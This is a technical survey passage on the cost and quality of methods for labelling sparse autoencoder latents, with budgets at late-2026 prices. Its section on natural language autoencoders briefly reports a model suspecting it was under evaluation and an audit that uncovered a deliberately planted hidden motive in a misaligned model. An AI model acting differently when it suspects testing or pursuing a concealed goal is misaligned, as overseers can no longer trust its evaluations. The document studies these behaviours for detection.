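Neuronpedia shows the tokens that each latent promotes and adds them to some of its prompts. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels based on such tokens alone. Their method, vocabulary projection, computes

w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

where v is the latent's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns an activation vector into logits. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest.

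For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix product takes about a billion operations per latent, so an A100 at the faster speed used earlier would process a million latents in about six seconds. Each latent still needs a call to the explainer. If the prompt, including the tokens and instructions, is 500 tokens long, a million labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 cost about $65, compared with $111 for labels from excerpts.

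A second method, TokenChange, runs the subject model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, increases the latent's activation and lists the tokens whose logits change most. This also captures effects that pass through later layers. It processes 1,024 tokens per latent, which costs about $43 per million latents for an 8-billion-parameter model at the A100 speed and price used earlier.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that both methods need 100 to 400 times less computation than collecting excerpts. This estimate appears to be wrong for TokenChange. The computation they estimate for all the neurons of Gemma 2 2B would process only about 8,000 tokens, but the model has about 240,000 neurons, and turning up each one separately takes about 245 million tokens. Collecting excerpts took only 3.2 million tokens because one run serves every neuron. Vocabulary projection does need much less computation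 than collecting excerpts, but it saves only a few minutes of processor time on a model of this size.

The team tested the labels in two ways. In the text test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. A label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. A useless label usually fails, because the latent is inactive on all ten sentences. In the effect test, GPT-4o mini had to pick which of three sets of text matched the label, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. Each set was generated with a different latent turned up.

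The table shows the percentage of labels that passed. Some dictionaries read the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to, and others read the output of the MLP, the block of a layer that contains its neurons.

| Dictionary | Text test: excerpts | Text test: both token lists | Text test: excerpts and promoted tokens | Effect test: excerpts | Effect test: promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
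| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 57 | 53 | 67 | 49 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56 | 23 | 62 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44 | 29 | 60 | 44 | 43 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 40 | 7 | 51 | 34 | 38 |

Token lists nearly match excerpts on the text test for Gemma's residual stream, but do far worse on the other dictionaries. They clearly beat excerpts on the effect test only for Gemma. Giving the explainer both token lists and excerpts improves labels most reliably, raising the text score by 6 to 15 points. The extra prompt tokens would cost perhaps $30 per million latents on Claude Haiku 5.5.

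The combination helps, for example, with a latent that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither list would reveal alone. When the team compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the excerpt label and the token label were similar in 41% of cases and described different aspects that made sense together in another 23%.

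Token lists can also help activate latents that seem dead. The team took latents with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each. Gemini wrote some of the prompts from the token-based labels, and others were assembled from the listed tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP ones. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Trying 140 listed tokens one at a time would cost about $12 per million latents with an 8-billion-parameter model, so this is a cheap check to run before discarding latents that seem dead. However, a single activation in 1,600 attempts does not prove that the label is right.

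Some latents may have no meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that labelling pipelines assume every latent has a meaning and overlook roles that latents acquire from how the dictionary is trained. They instead study the weights, without activation data, and test their conclusions by removing latents.

### Asking the subject model what a latent means

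The subject model can also describe its own latents. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) adapts two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, which insert an activation into a prompt and let the model explain it. The prompt asks what the word "X" means. At an early layer, the software replaces the vector at X with the latent's direction, multiplied by a chosen scale, and the model completes the sentence "The meaning of the word X is".

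The scale matters a great deal. If it is too low, the answers contradict each other, and if it is too high, they become generic definitions of a word or phrase. The best value differs between latents, so the team generated 32 answers per latent at scales from 0 to 200 and ranked them by

α × self-similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

Self-similarity measures how closely the layer 16 vector at the end of the prompt points in the latent's direction. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. The weight α balances the two after rescaling.

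On a sample from Gemma 2B, Llama 70B judged that the self-explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels about half the time. The team checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a strict standard, only Neuronpedia's label was right in 21 cases and only the self-explanation in 20. Under a looser standard, which accepted a description of a word's meaning in place of the word itself, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia's label in nine. Neuronpedia's labels came from GPT-3.5, which had seen only a few excerpts, and the self-explanations had several attempts per latent, so the result is weak evidence of how the method compares with a current explainer.

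The method works poorly for latents that respond to spelling. One latent is active on words starting with "Char", and the model described it as "a give or gift", apparently from "charity". Asking the model to repeat X four times works better for such latents but requires a second prompt.

If each prompt takes 25 tokens and each answer 30, then 32 answers for each of a million latents come to 1.8 billion tokens. On Gemma 2B this would cost roughly $23 if the software used the A100 as efficiently as the fastest collection run described earlier, or $470 if it were only as efficient as the slowest. Generation tends to be closer to the slow end. Both terms of the ranking are available before the model generates any text, so the software could run the prompt at all 32 scales and generate answers for only the three most promising, which would halve the computation and avoid most of the generation.

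In 2024 this method was cheaper than sending excerpts to GPT-4. It is no longer clearly cheaper than using Claude Haiku 5.5, which produces a million labels for $111, and running it on an 8-billion-parameter subject model would cost about three times as much as on Gemma 2B. Kharlapenko and colleagues were not confident that people should prefer the method to ordinary labelling. It suits a researcher who already has the subject model loaded and wants a second label for a few latents.

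### Training an explainer to read vectors

A trained explainer does not need 32 attempts to label a latent. The explainers trained by Li and colleagues and by He and colleagues each take a latent's vector and write one label. Their scores are covered in the account of Transluce.

He and colleagues deal with the scale by matching the length of the vector already in the prompt:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) × v

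Here h is the explainer's own vector at a placeholder token, v is the latent's direction, and the bars denote length. Li and colleagues instead insert v where the explainer would normally receive a word. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the subject model's, a trained matrix converts between them.

A prompt and label might take 70 tokens, so a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter explainer would cost an estimated $3 to $60. The training data can be cheap too. Li and colleagues worked with about 4 million latents for Llama 3.1 8B. When trained on 0.8% of the training data, or around 32,000 latents, their explainer did about as well as a baseline that copies the label of the most similar latent in the full training set. Claude Haiku 5.5 could label those 32,000 latents for less than $4. But it could label the other 4 million for about $440, so the saving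 from using an explainer would have to cover the staff time for training it.

A trained explainer may not transfer well to another subject model. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B explained its own latents better than other models did, including the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A project covering ten subject models might therefore need ten explainers, while one commercial model can read excerpts from all ten.

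Quality is a stronger argument for the trained explainer. On two layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, texts written from the labels of He and colleagues activated the latent 5 to 9 percentage points more often than texts written from Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B. One Gemma latent had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development", and a text written from it did not activate the latent. The trained explainer's label named the Dart programming language and several Dart terms, and a text written from that label activated the latent strongly. However, that text contained nearly every term in the label, which is the weakness of this test mentioned earlier.

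### Dictionaries with built-in names

Training could also give each latent a name. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder to keep each latent's direction close to the vector of some token in the subject model's vocabulary, and uses that token as the latent's name.

For latent i with direction dᵢ, the alignment score is

sᵢ = maxᵥ cos(dᵢ, wᵥ)

where wᵥ is the input vector of token v. The training loss is the usual reconstruction error minus λ times the average of these scores, so a larger λ pulls the latents harder towards tokens. The nearest token can change during training.

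In GPT-2 Small, 89% to 94% of the latents in layers 0 to 10 scored at least 0.8, as did 68.5% in layer 11. Latents in an ordinary dictionary mostly scored 0.1 to 0.2, so naming them afterwards by their nearest token would not work. Both kinds of dictionary explained 96.5% of the variance in the activations, so the names caused almost no loss of accuracy. Forcing every latent to equal a token vector exactly made the reconstruction much worse.

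Llama 3.1 8B needed a λ 50 times as large. With that setting, 119,016 of the 128,256 latents in its first layer (92.8%) reached 0.8. Alignment was lower in layer 15 and unstable in the last layer. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analyses 3.5 million latents from five models, reports a similar pattern in ordinary dictionaries, where latents that respond to a single vocabulary item are concentrated in layer 0.

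The 90% figure counts every latent in the dictionary, including any that are never active. Reconstruction does not constrain such latents, so the alignment term can move them to a token freely, and the share among latents in regular use could be lower. Training also rewards high alignment, which does not show that a name predicts where its latent is active. The evidence for that consists of examples, such as a sentence about a café on Baker Street that activated latents with names including "located", "Street" and "corner".

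A single token leaves out most of what a good label contains. The name "stop" would not distinguish a latent for "don't stop" from one for every "stop", or from one that predicts the word. Latents can also share a name, and Llama's first layer has about 1.5 aligned latents per name. Zhang and colleagues call the name a starting point for inspection and warn against reading it as an explanation.

Labelling all 128,256 latents with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $14. The built-in names avoid that cost, but only for someone already planning to train a new dictionary, and comparing every latent with every token adds computation to the training. For Llama, one such comparison takes about eight times as much computation as running the subject model on a training batch, and the team made it only once every 50 steps.

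### Scoring without labels or a large model

None of these methods reduces the cost of checking a label, which is usually most of the total cost. Intruder detection, the label-free test described earlier, still needs a capable model. Paulo and Belrose found that Llama 3.1 8B picked the intruder only 27% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Their other test, which compares the excerpts with each other, needs only a small embedding model. Testing a million latents this way, with 100 excerpts of 32 tokens per latent, would cost less than $10 in processor time, compared with $1,680 for detection on Claude Haiku 5.5.

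The loss in quality may be smaller than this difference suggests. Across 56 latents, the embedding scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's accuracy at finding intruders. The correlation was 0.50 for detection, which requires a label and a large model, and 0.69 for fuzzing. With so few latents, the 95% interval for 0.48 runs from about 0.25 to 0.66, so the data don't show whether the embedding test or detection correlates better with people's accuracy. The comparison also favours label-free tests, because the people's task was label-free too. The embedding test is a cheap way to compare the average quality of dictionaries, but it can't be used to check whether a particular label is true.

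### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that needs no dictionary. It trains one model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. A project pays only once to label a dictionary, whereas a user of this method pays to generate new text for each activation they want explained.

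The describing model, or verbalizer, starts as a copy of the subject model and receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one under study. Both train to minimise

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the team first fine-tunes both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a model might be processing at a given point in a text.

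Success is measured as the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. This share is 0.3 to 0.4 after fine-tuning and later rises to 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At the rental price quoted earlier, that costs about $1,620, excluding the fine-tuning. Labelling a million latents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and scoring each on 100 excerpts costs a similar amount, $1,790.

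Each description takes about 500 output tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. The verbalizer is as large as the subject model, so the table uses the output prices of a small and a large commercial model as rough guides to its cost.

| Activations described | Output tokens | At Claude Haiku 5.5's price | At Claude Fable 5.2's price |
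|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 1.3 cents | $1 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | $2.50 | $200 |
| 10 million | 5 billion | $2,500 | $200,000 |

Running a dictionary on 10 million tokens costs a few dollars and the labels already exist, so a dictionary is far cheaper than describing activations when monitoring a model continuously. For a single short prompt, describing activations can be cheaper. Describing 100 activations at the Haiku price costs 2.5 cents, while labelling up to 30,000 latents that are active on the prompt costs about $3.30 without scores. This assumes that someone has already trained the autoencoder, as Anthropic has for several open models.

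The price also limits how much of a transcript researchers read. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in an evaluation, the team sampled 50 tokens from each response. On one test, the model stated this suspicion in its responses more often than the descriptions revealed it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the sample apparently missed the relevant part.

The descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, but checking the last ten tokens instead of one requires generating ten times as much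 text. Removing a true claim from a description tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors.

The method has still led to discoveries. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a separate test, agents had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the autoencoder could find it without access to the training data, while a dictionary did not reliably help. The dictionary's latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The test covered only one model with one planted motive, and the dictionary's training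 data contained nothing about that motive.

The verbalizer can label latents too. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* reports that researchers at Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, gave the verbalizer a latent's direction instead of a full activation. If these descriptions are also 500 tokens long, a million of them would cost $250 at Claude Haiku 5.5's output price, more than twice as much as ordinary labels from excerpts.

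## The cases compared, and a budget for ten million latents at late-2026 prices

The projects covered so far used similar amounts of text to write a label but spent very different amounts on checking it. In the table, dollar figures are at the prices of the time, and a unit is a neuron, one direction of a neuron or a latent.

| Project | Units labelled | Candidates per unit | Excerpts scored per unit | Input tokens per unit | Dollars per million units | Left out of the total |
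|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1 | 10 | about 14,900 | about $133,000, by EleutherAI's later estimate | OpenAI's own computing costs |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | 1.5 million latents (an estimate) | 1 | 5, judging by the price | 1,740 | $870 with Llama, $5,700 with Claude | Collection, and 65 of the 70 excerpts in its experiments |
| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | 917,504 directions | 25 | 625 | 55,400 for writing, up to 81,000 for scoring | $23,000 | Collection, and training the explainer and simulator |
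| Neuronpedia with GPT-4o mini, 2024 | part of the site's 50 million labels | 1 | none | about 2,340 | about $370 | Scoring, servers and staff |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | about 500 latents in the main tests | 1 | 200, on each of two tests | about 74,900 | about $25,900 | Collection |

Writing one label took about 960 to 2,340 input tokens in every project. Collection was a small expense where we can estimate it.

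Scoring made up about 98% of the cost in Paulo and colleagues' setup, 43% in EleutherAI's 2024 estimate with Claude, 24% at Transluce and 0% for Neuronpedia's unscored labels. Most of this spread comes from how many excerpts each project scored per label and how much each excerpt cost to score. Paulo and colleagues scored each label 400 times across both tests, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Transluce scored each label on 25 excerpts, using a small model trained for the task.

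The dollar figures also measure different things. Transluce reported what it spent. Paulo and colleagues used processors provided by the cloud company CoreWeave, but calculated what their method would cost at commercial prices.

### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their small models, and OpenAI also matches Anthropic's ordinary rates for its top model, but their cache prices differ. The language model prices below are from November 2026. The embedding prices are from April 2026, as listed by the third-party site *OpenAI API Pricing*.

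| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Batch input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 0.40 | 40 | 4 / 20 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.02 | – | – | 0.01 / – |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 0.13 | – | – | 0.065 / – |

Both companies also halve the cached price for batch requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so a project can't save money by putting thousands of latents into one prompt.

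These prices may not last long. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the company cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 on 30 July 2026. GPT-6 Luna, the model's successor, has an input price of $0.10.

The price of an open-weight model depends on who runs it and how efficiently. With H100s rented at $2.82 an hour, Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking works out at about $0.45 per million input tokens, or 4.5 times the list price of Claude Haiku 5.5. Output would cost more because the model generates it one token at a time. Renting GPUs to run a very large open-weight model therefore makes little sense for plain labelling, unless the project needs token probabilities that commercial providers don't return.

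### Four designs for ten million latents

This budget assumes a dictionary that has 10 million latents, reads one layer of Gemma 2 9B and has 50 latents active on each token. The average latent is active once in 200,000 tokens, so the 10 million tokens that EleutherAI recommends as a minimum would contain only 50 of its activations. The budget therefore assumes a billion tokens, which would contain about 140 activations of a latent that is active once in 7 million tokens.

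The subject model needs about 18 billion operations per token and the encoder about 72 billion. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, the run takes 62 GPU-hours and costs about $180. The encoder's weights alone take up 72 GB, so the software would have to split the work between at least two cards.

**Label only.** With EleutherAI's 2024 prompt and Claude Haiku 5.5's batch price, a million labels cost

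963 × $0.05 + 30 × $0.25 = $56

so 10 million cost about $560.

**Label and fuzzing on 100 excerpts.** Paulo and colleagues counted 19,600 input tokens per latent for fuzzing, of which 14,200 are the same in every prompt, and 249 output tokens. With batch and cache discounts, a million latents cost

14,200 × $0.005 + 5,400 × $0.05 + 249 × $0.25 = $403

For 10 million latents, fuzzing costs about $4,030 and the total is $4,590.

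**Labels and embedding scores for all latents, and fuzzing for the tenth with the lowest scores.** Embedding scoring takes 4,000 tokens per latent, or 40 billion for all ten million, which cost $400 with OpenAI's small embedding model. Fuzzing the million latents with the lowest embedding scores adds $403. The total, including labels, is $1,360.

**Best of 25 with a fine-tuned simulator.** Transluce used 2,214 input and 26 output tokens per candidate. For 10 million latents with 25 candidates each, writing costs

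10 × 25 × (2,214 × $0.05 + 26 × $0.25) = $29,300

Scoring with Transluce's simulator would take about 31,500 hours on the A100s Transluce used. An H100 is rated at a little over three times the speed of an A100, so if the simulator ran equally efficiently on both, scoring would take about 9,900 hours on H100s and cost $28,000. If the H100 were only twice as fast in practice, scoring would cost $44,000.

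| Ten million latents | List price | With batch discount | With batch and cache discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | $1,110 | $560 | $560 |
| Label, fuzzing on 100 excerpts | $22,000 | $11,000 | $4,590 |
| Label, embedding scores, fuzzing for the lowest tenth | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,360 |
| Best of 25, fine-tuned simulator | $86,600 | $57,300 | $57,300 |

Each total excludes hosting and the $180 for collection. At Neuronpedia's 67 KB per latent, database disks for 10 million latents would cost about $77 a month.

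The second design would have cost about $71,000 at $0.34 per million tokens, the price for Llama 3.1 70B implied by Paulo and colleagues' 2025 cost estimates. It now costs about a fifteenth of that, partly because models are cheaper and partly because the 2025 figure includes no discounts.

The fourth design also requires someone to train a simulator, though a new project may not need its own. Fuzzing all 25 candidates on 25 excerpts each with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $25,000, or about $36,000 with excerpts as long as Transluce's. In 2024 a fine-tuned simulator was by far the cheaper way to score that many candidates, but it is no longer clearly cheaper. Transluce also fine-tuned its explainer through OpenAI, which has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users. A new project would have to fine-tune an open-weight explainer or use an ordinary one, as this budget assumes.

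### What caching saves on fuzzing

Caching lowers the batch price of fuzzing 10 million latents from $10,400 to $4,030, a saving of 61%. The cost of the repeated tokens drops from $7,100 to $710. The labels and excerpts, which change from call to call, make up most of the remaining cost, at $2,700.

The full saving requires every call to find the saved opening. If a share h of calls finds it, and every other call pays to save it again, the repeated tokens cost

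0.1 × h + 1.25 × (1 − h)

times the ordinary price. Caching therefore saves money only if h is above about 22%. At 50%, fuzzing would cost $8,100, and most of the saving would be gone. It is worth checking the share of cached tokens on the first few thousand calls before submitting 200 million of them.

Each fuzzing prompt repeats about 710 tokens, which is enough for caching on Claude Haiku 5.5 but below OpenAI's minimum of 1,024. Adding about 314 tokens of worked examples to every prompt would meet that minimum and bring the cost of fuzzing with GPT-6 Luna to about $4,350, which is $310 more than with Claude.

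Only 397 tokens of the label prompt repeat between requests, which is too few for either company's caching discount. Extending the repeated part to 512 tokens would make it eligible on Claude and lower the cost of 10 million labels from $560 to about $380.

Caching also weakens the case for putting more excerpts into each scoring prompt. Using ten excerpts instead of five would halve the number of calls, but it would save only about $355 on the repeated tokens and might make the answers less accurate.

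### A short fuzzing test instead of an embedding filter

The third design costs 70% less than the second, but embedding scores are not very good at identifying the labels with the lowest fuzzing scores. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the two scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the lowest tenth by embedding contains about 28% of the lowest tenth by fuzzing, compared with 10% for a random selection. Nearly three quarters of the labels that do worst on fuzzing would therefore never reach the second stage.

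Detection scores match embedding scores more closely, with a correlation of 0.71. By the same calculation, the filter would catch about half of the labels that do worst on detection. Running detection on the lowest tenth would cost $375, slightly less than fuzzing.

A project with the same budget could instead run fuzzing on every latent with 20 excerpts. This costs $810, almost exactly as much as the embedding scores and the second-stage fuzzing combined. To estimate how informative so short a test is, let b be the standard deviation of the labels' true accuracies, p their typical accuracy and m the number of excerpts. The correlation between the short test and a very long one is then about

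√( b² / (b² + p(1 − p)/m) )

In Paulo and colleagues' standard setup, the middle half of the labels scored between 0.67 and 0.86, with a median of 0.76, which suggests b is about 0.14. With m = 20, the correlation is 0.83, and the lowest tenth on the short test would contain about 60% of the true lowest tenth. Giving those latents another 80 excerpts would cost an extra $320.

An embedding filter made more sense in 2025, when fuzzing on Llama cost over 13 times as much as embedding scoring. It can still be useful to someone who runs the embedding model on their own hardware. A 400-million-parameter model could process the 40 billion tokens for about $60 if it used an H100 as efficiently as assumed for collection, though small models are often less efficient.

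### Which assumption moves the total most

The next table starts from the second design with both discounts, plus collection, for a total of $4,770. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Changed from | Changed to | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1 billion tokens | 100 million | $4,610 |
| Corpus | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion | $6,350 |
| Excerpts scored | 100 | 20 | $1,540 |
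| Excerpts scored | 100 | 200 | $8,800 |
| Reasoning before each scoring answer | none | 200 tokens | $14,800 |
| Model that writes the labels | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $48,700 |
| Candidates, each scored on 100 excerpts | 1 | 25 | $115,000 |
| Model for labels and scores | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $325,000 |

The choice of model affects the total cost most because list prices differ by a factor of 80. Doubling the model's price or the number of candidates would raise the total by 96%. Doubling the number of excerpts would raise it by 85%, and doubling the corpus by only 4%.

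The cost of reasoning is easy to overlook. Each scoring answer is only about 12 tokens long, so even brief reasoning multiplies the output, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens. A project should turn reasoning off for scoring, or at least test whether it changes the scores.

There is little evidence that scoring benefits from an expensive model. When Paulo and colleagues gave different models the same labels to score by fuzzing, the median score was 0.76 with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the weaker Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old, but the result suggests spending extra money on the labels first.

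### Stronger explainers and agents

Stronger explainers have written better labels by some tests but not others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels did no better than Llama 3.1 70B's on fuzzing and detection, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's clearly beat GPT-4o mini's when He and colleagues checked whether texts written from a label activate the latent. Writing such a text requires a more precise label than sorting existing excerpts, for which a vague one can be enough.

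At batch prices, labelling all 10 million latents once would cost about $11,100 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, and $44,500 with Claude Fable 5.2. The Fable 5.2 cost is close to that of the best-of-25 design.

Agents are another way to spend more on each label. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 first proposes four explanations of a latent from its ten most activating excerpts. It then writes a test sentence for each explanation, and the software runs it through the subject model and reports the latent's activation. Depending on the result, the agent accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewrites it or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations, so a latent with two unrelated meanings can get a label that names both.

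The agent's experiments corrected the label of one latent in Qwen3-4B. GPT-5, reading only the excerpts, had labelled it as English negative contractions using "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Excerpts alone may not reveal such an error, because they can all fit both labels.

The team compared the agent with Neuronpedia's ordinary method, run with GPT-5, on ten random latents from each of four layers in each of three models. In the first test, a model wrote sentences from the label, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the latent at least half as strongly as the top excerpt of the original ten. The success rate averaged over the 12 layers was 0.59 for the agent and 0.30 for the ordinary method. In the second test, simulation on new excerpts, the agent averaged 0.71 and the ordinary method 0.64.

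Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from the experiments rather than a stronger explainer. However, the first test closely resembles what the agent does while it refines a label, which gives the agent an advantage, and ten latents per layer is a small sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored slightly lower on average than Delphi's ordinary labels. Agents seem to improve labels most on tests that use newly written text, and little or not at all on tests that use existing excerpts.

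*SAGE* reports about 26,500 tokens per turn when the agent starts with ten explanations. Starting with 15 raised token use by 19% and simulation accuracy by only 0.003. The paper doesn't report how many turns a latent takes. If it takes ten, and a tenth of the tokens are output, a latent would cost about 56 cents at GPT-5's April 2026 price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or about 3.7 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5.

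That is close to the low end for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which would cost 3.9 to 17 cents per latent if it used as many tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5 as on its predecessor. Running it on 10 million latents would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million, so even at late-2026 prices, an agent is affordable only for a selection of latents. Running it on 10,000 would cost $390 to $1,700.

A project could choose which labels to rewrite by generation scoring, in which a model writes sentences from the label and the software checks whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels in 2024 and found that, for a significant fraction, none of the sentences activated the latent. If Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote ten sentences of 25 tokens for each of 10 million latents, from prompts of 200 tokens, this would cost about $725 at the batch price. Running the sentences through Gemma 2 9B would add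 about $90. Rewriting the worst tenth of the labels with Claude Fable 5.2 would then cost about $4,450, a tenth of the price of using it for the whole dictionary.
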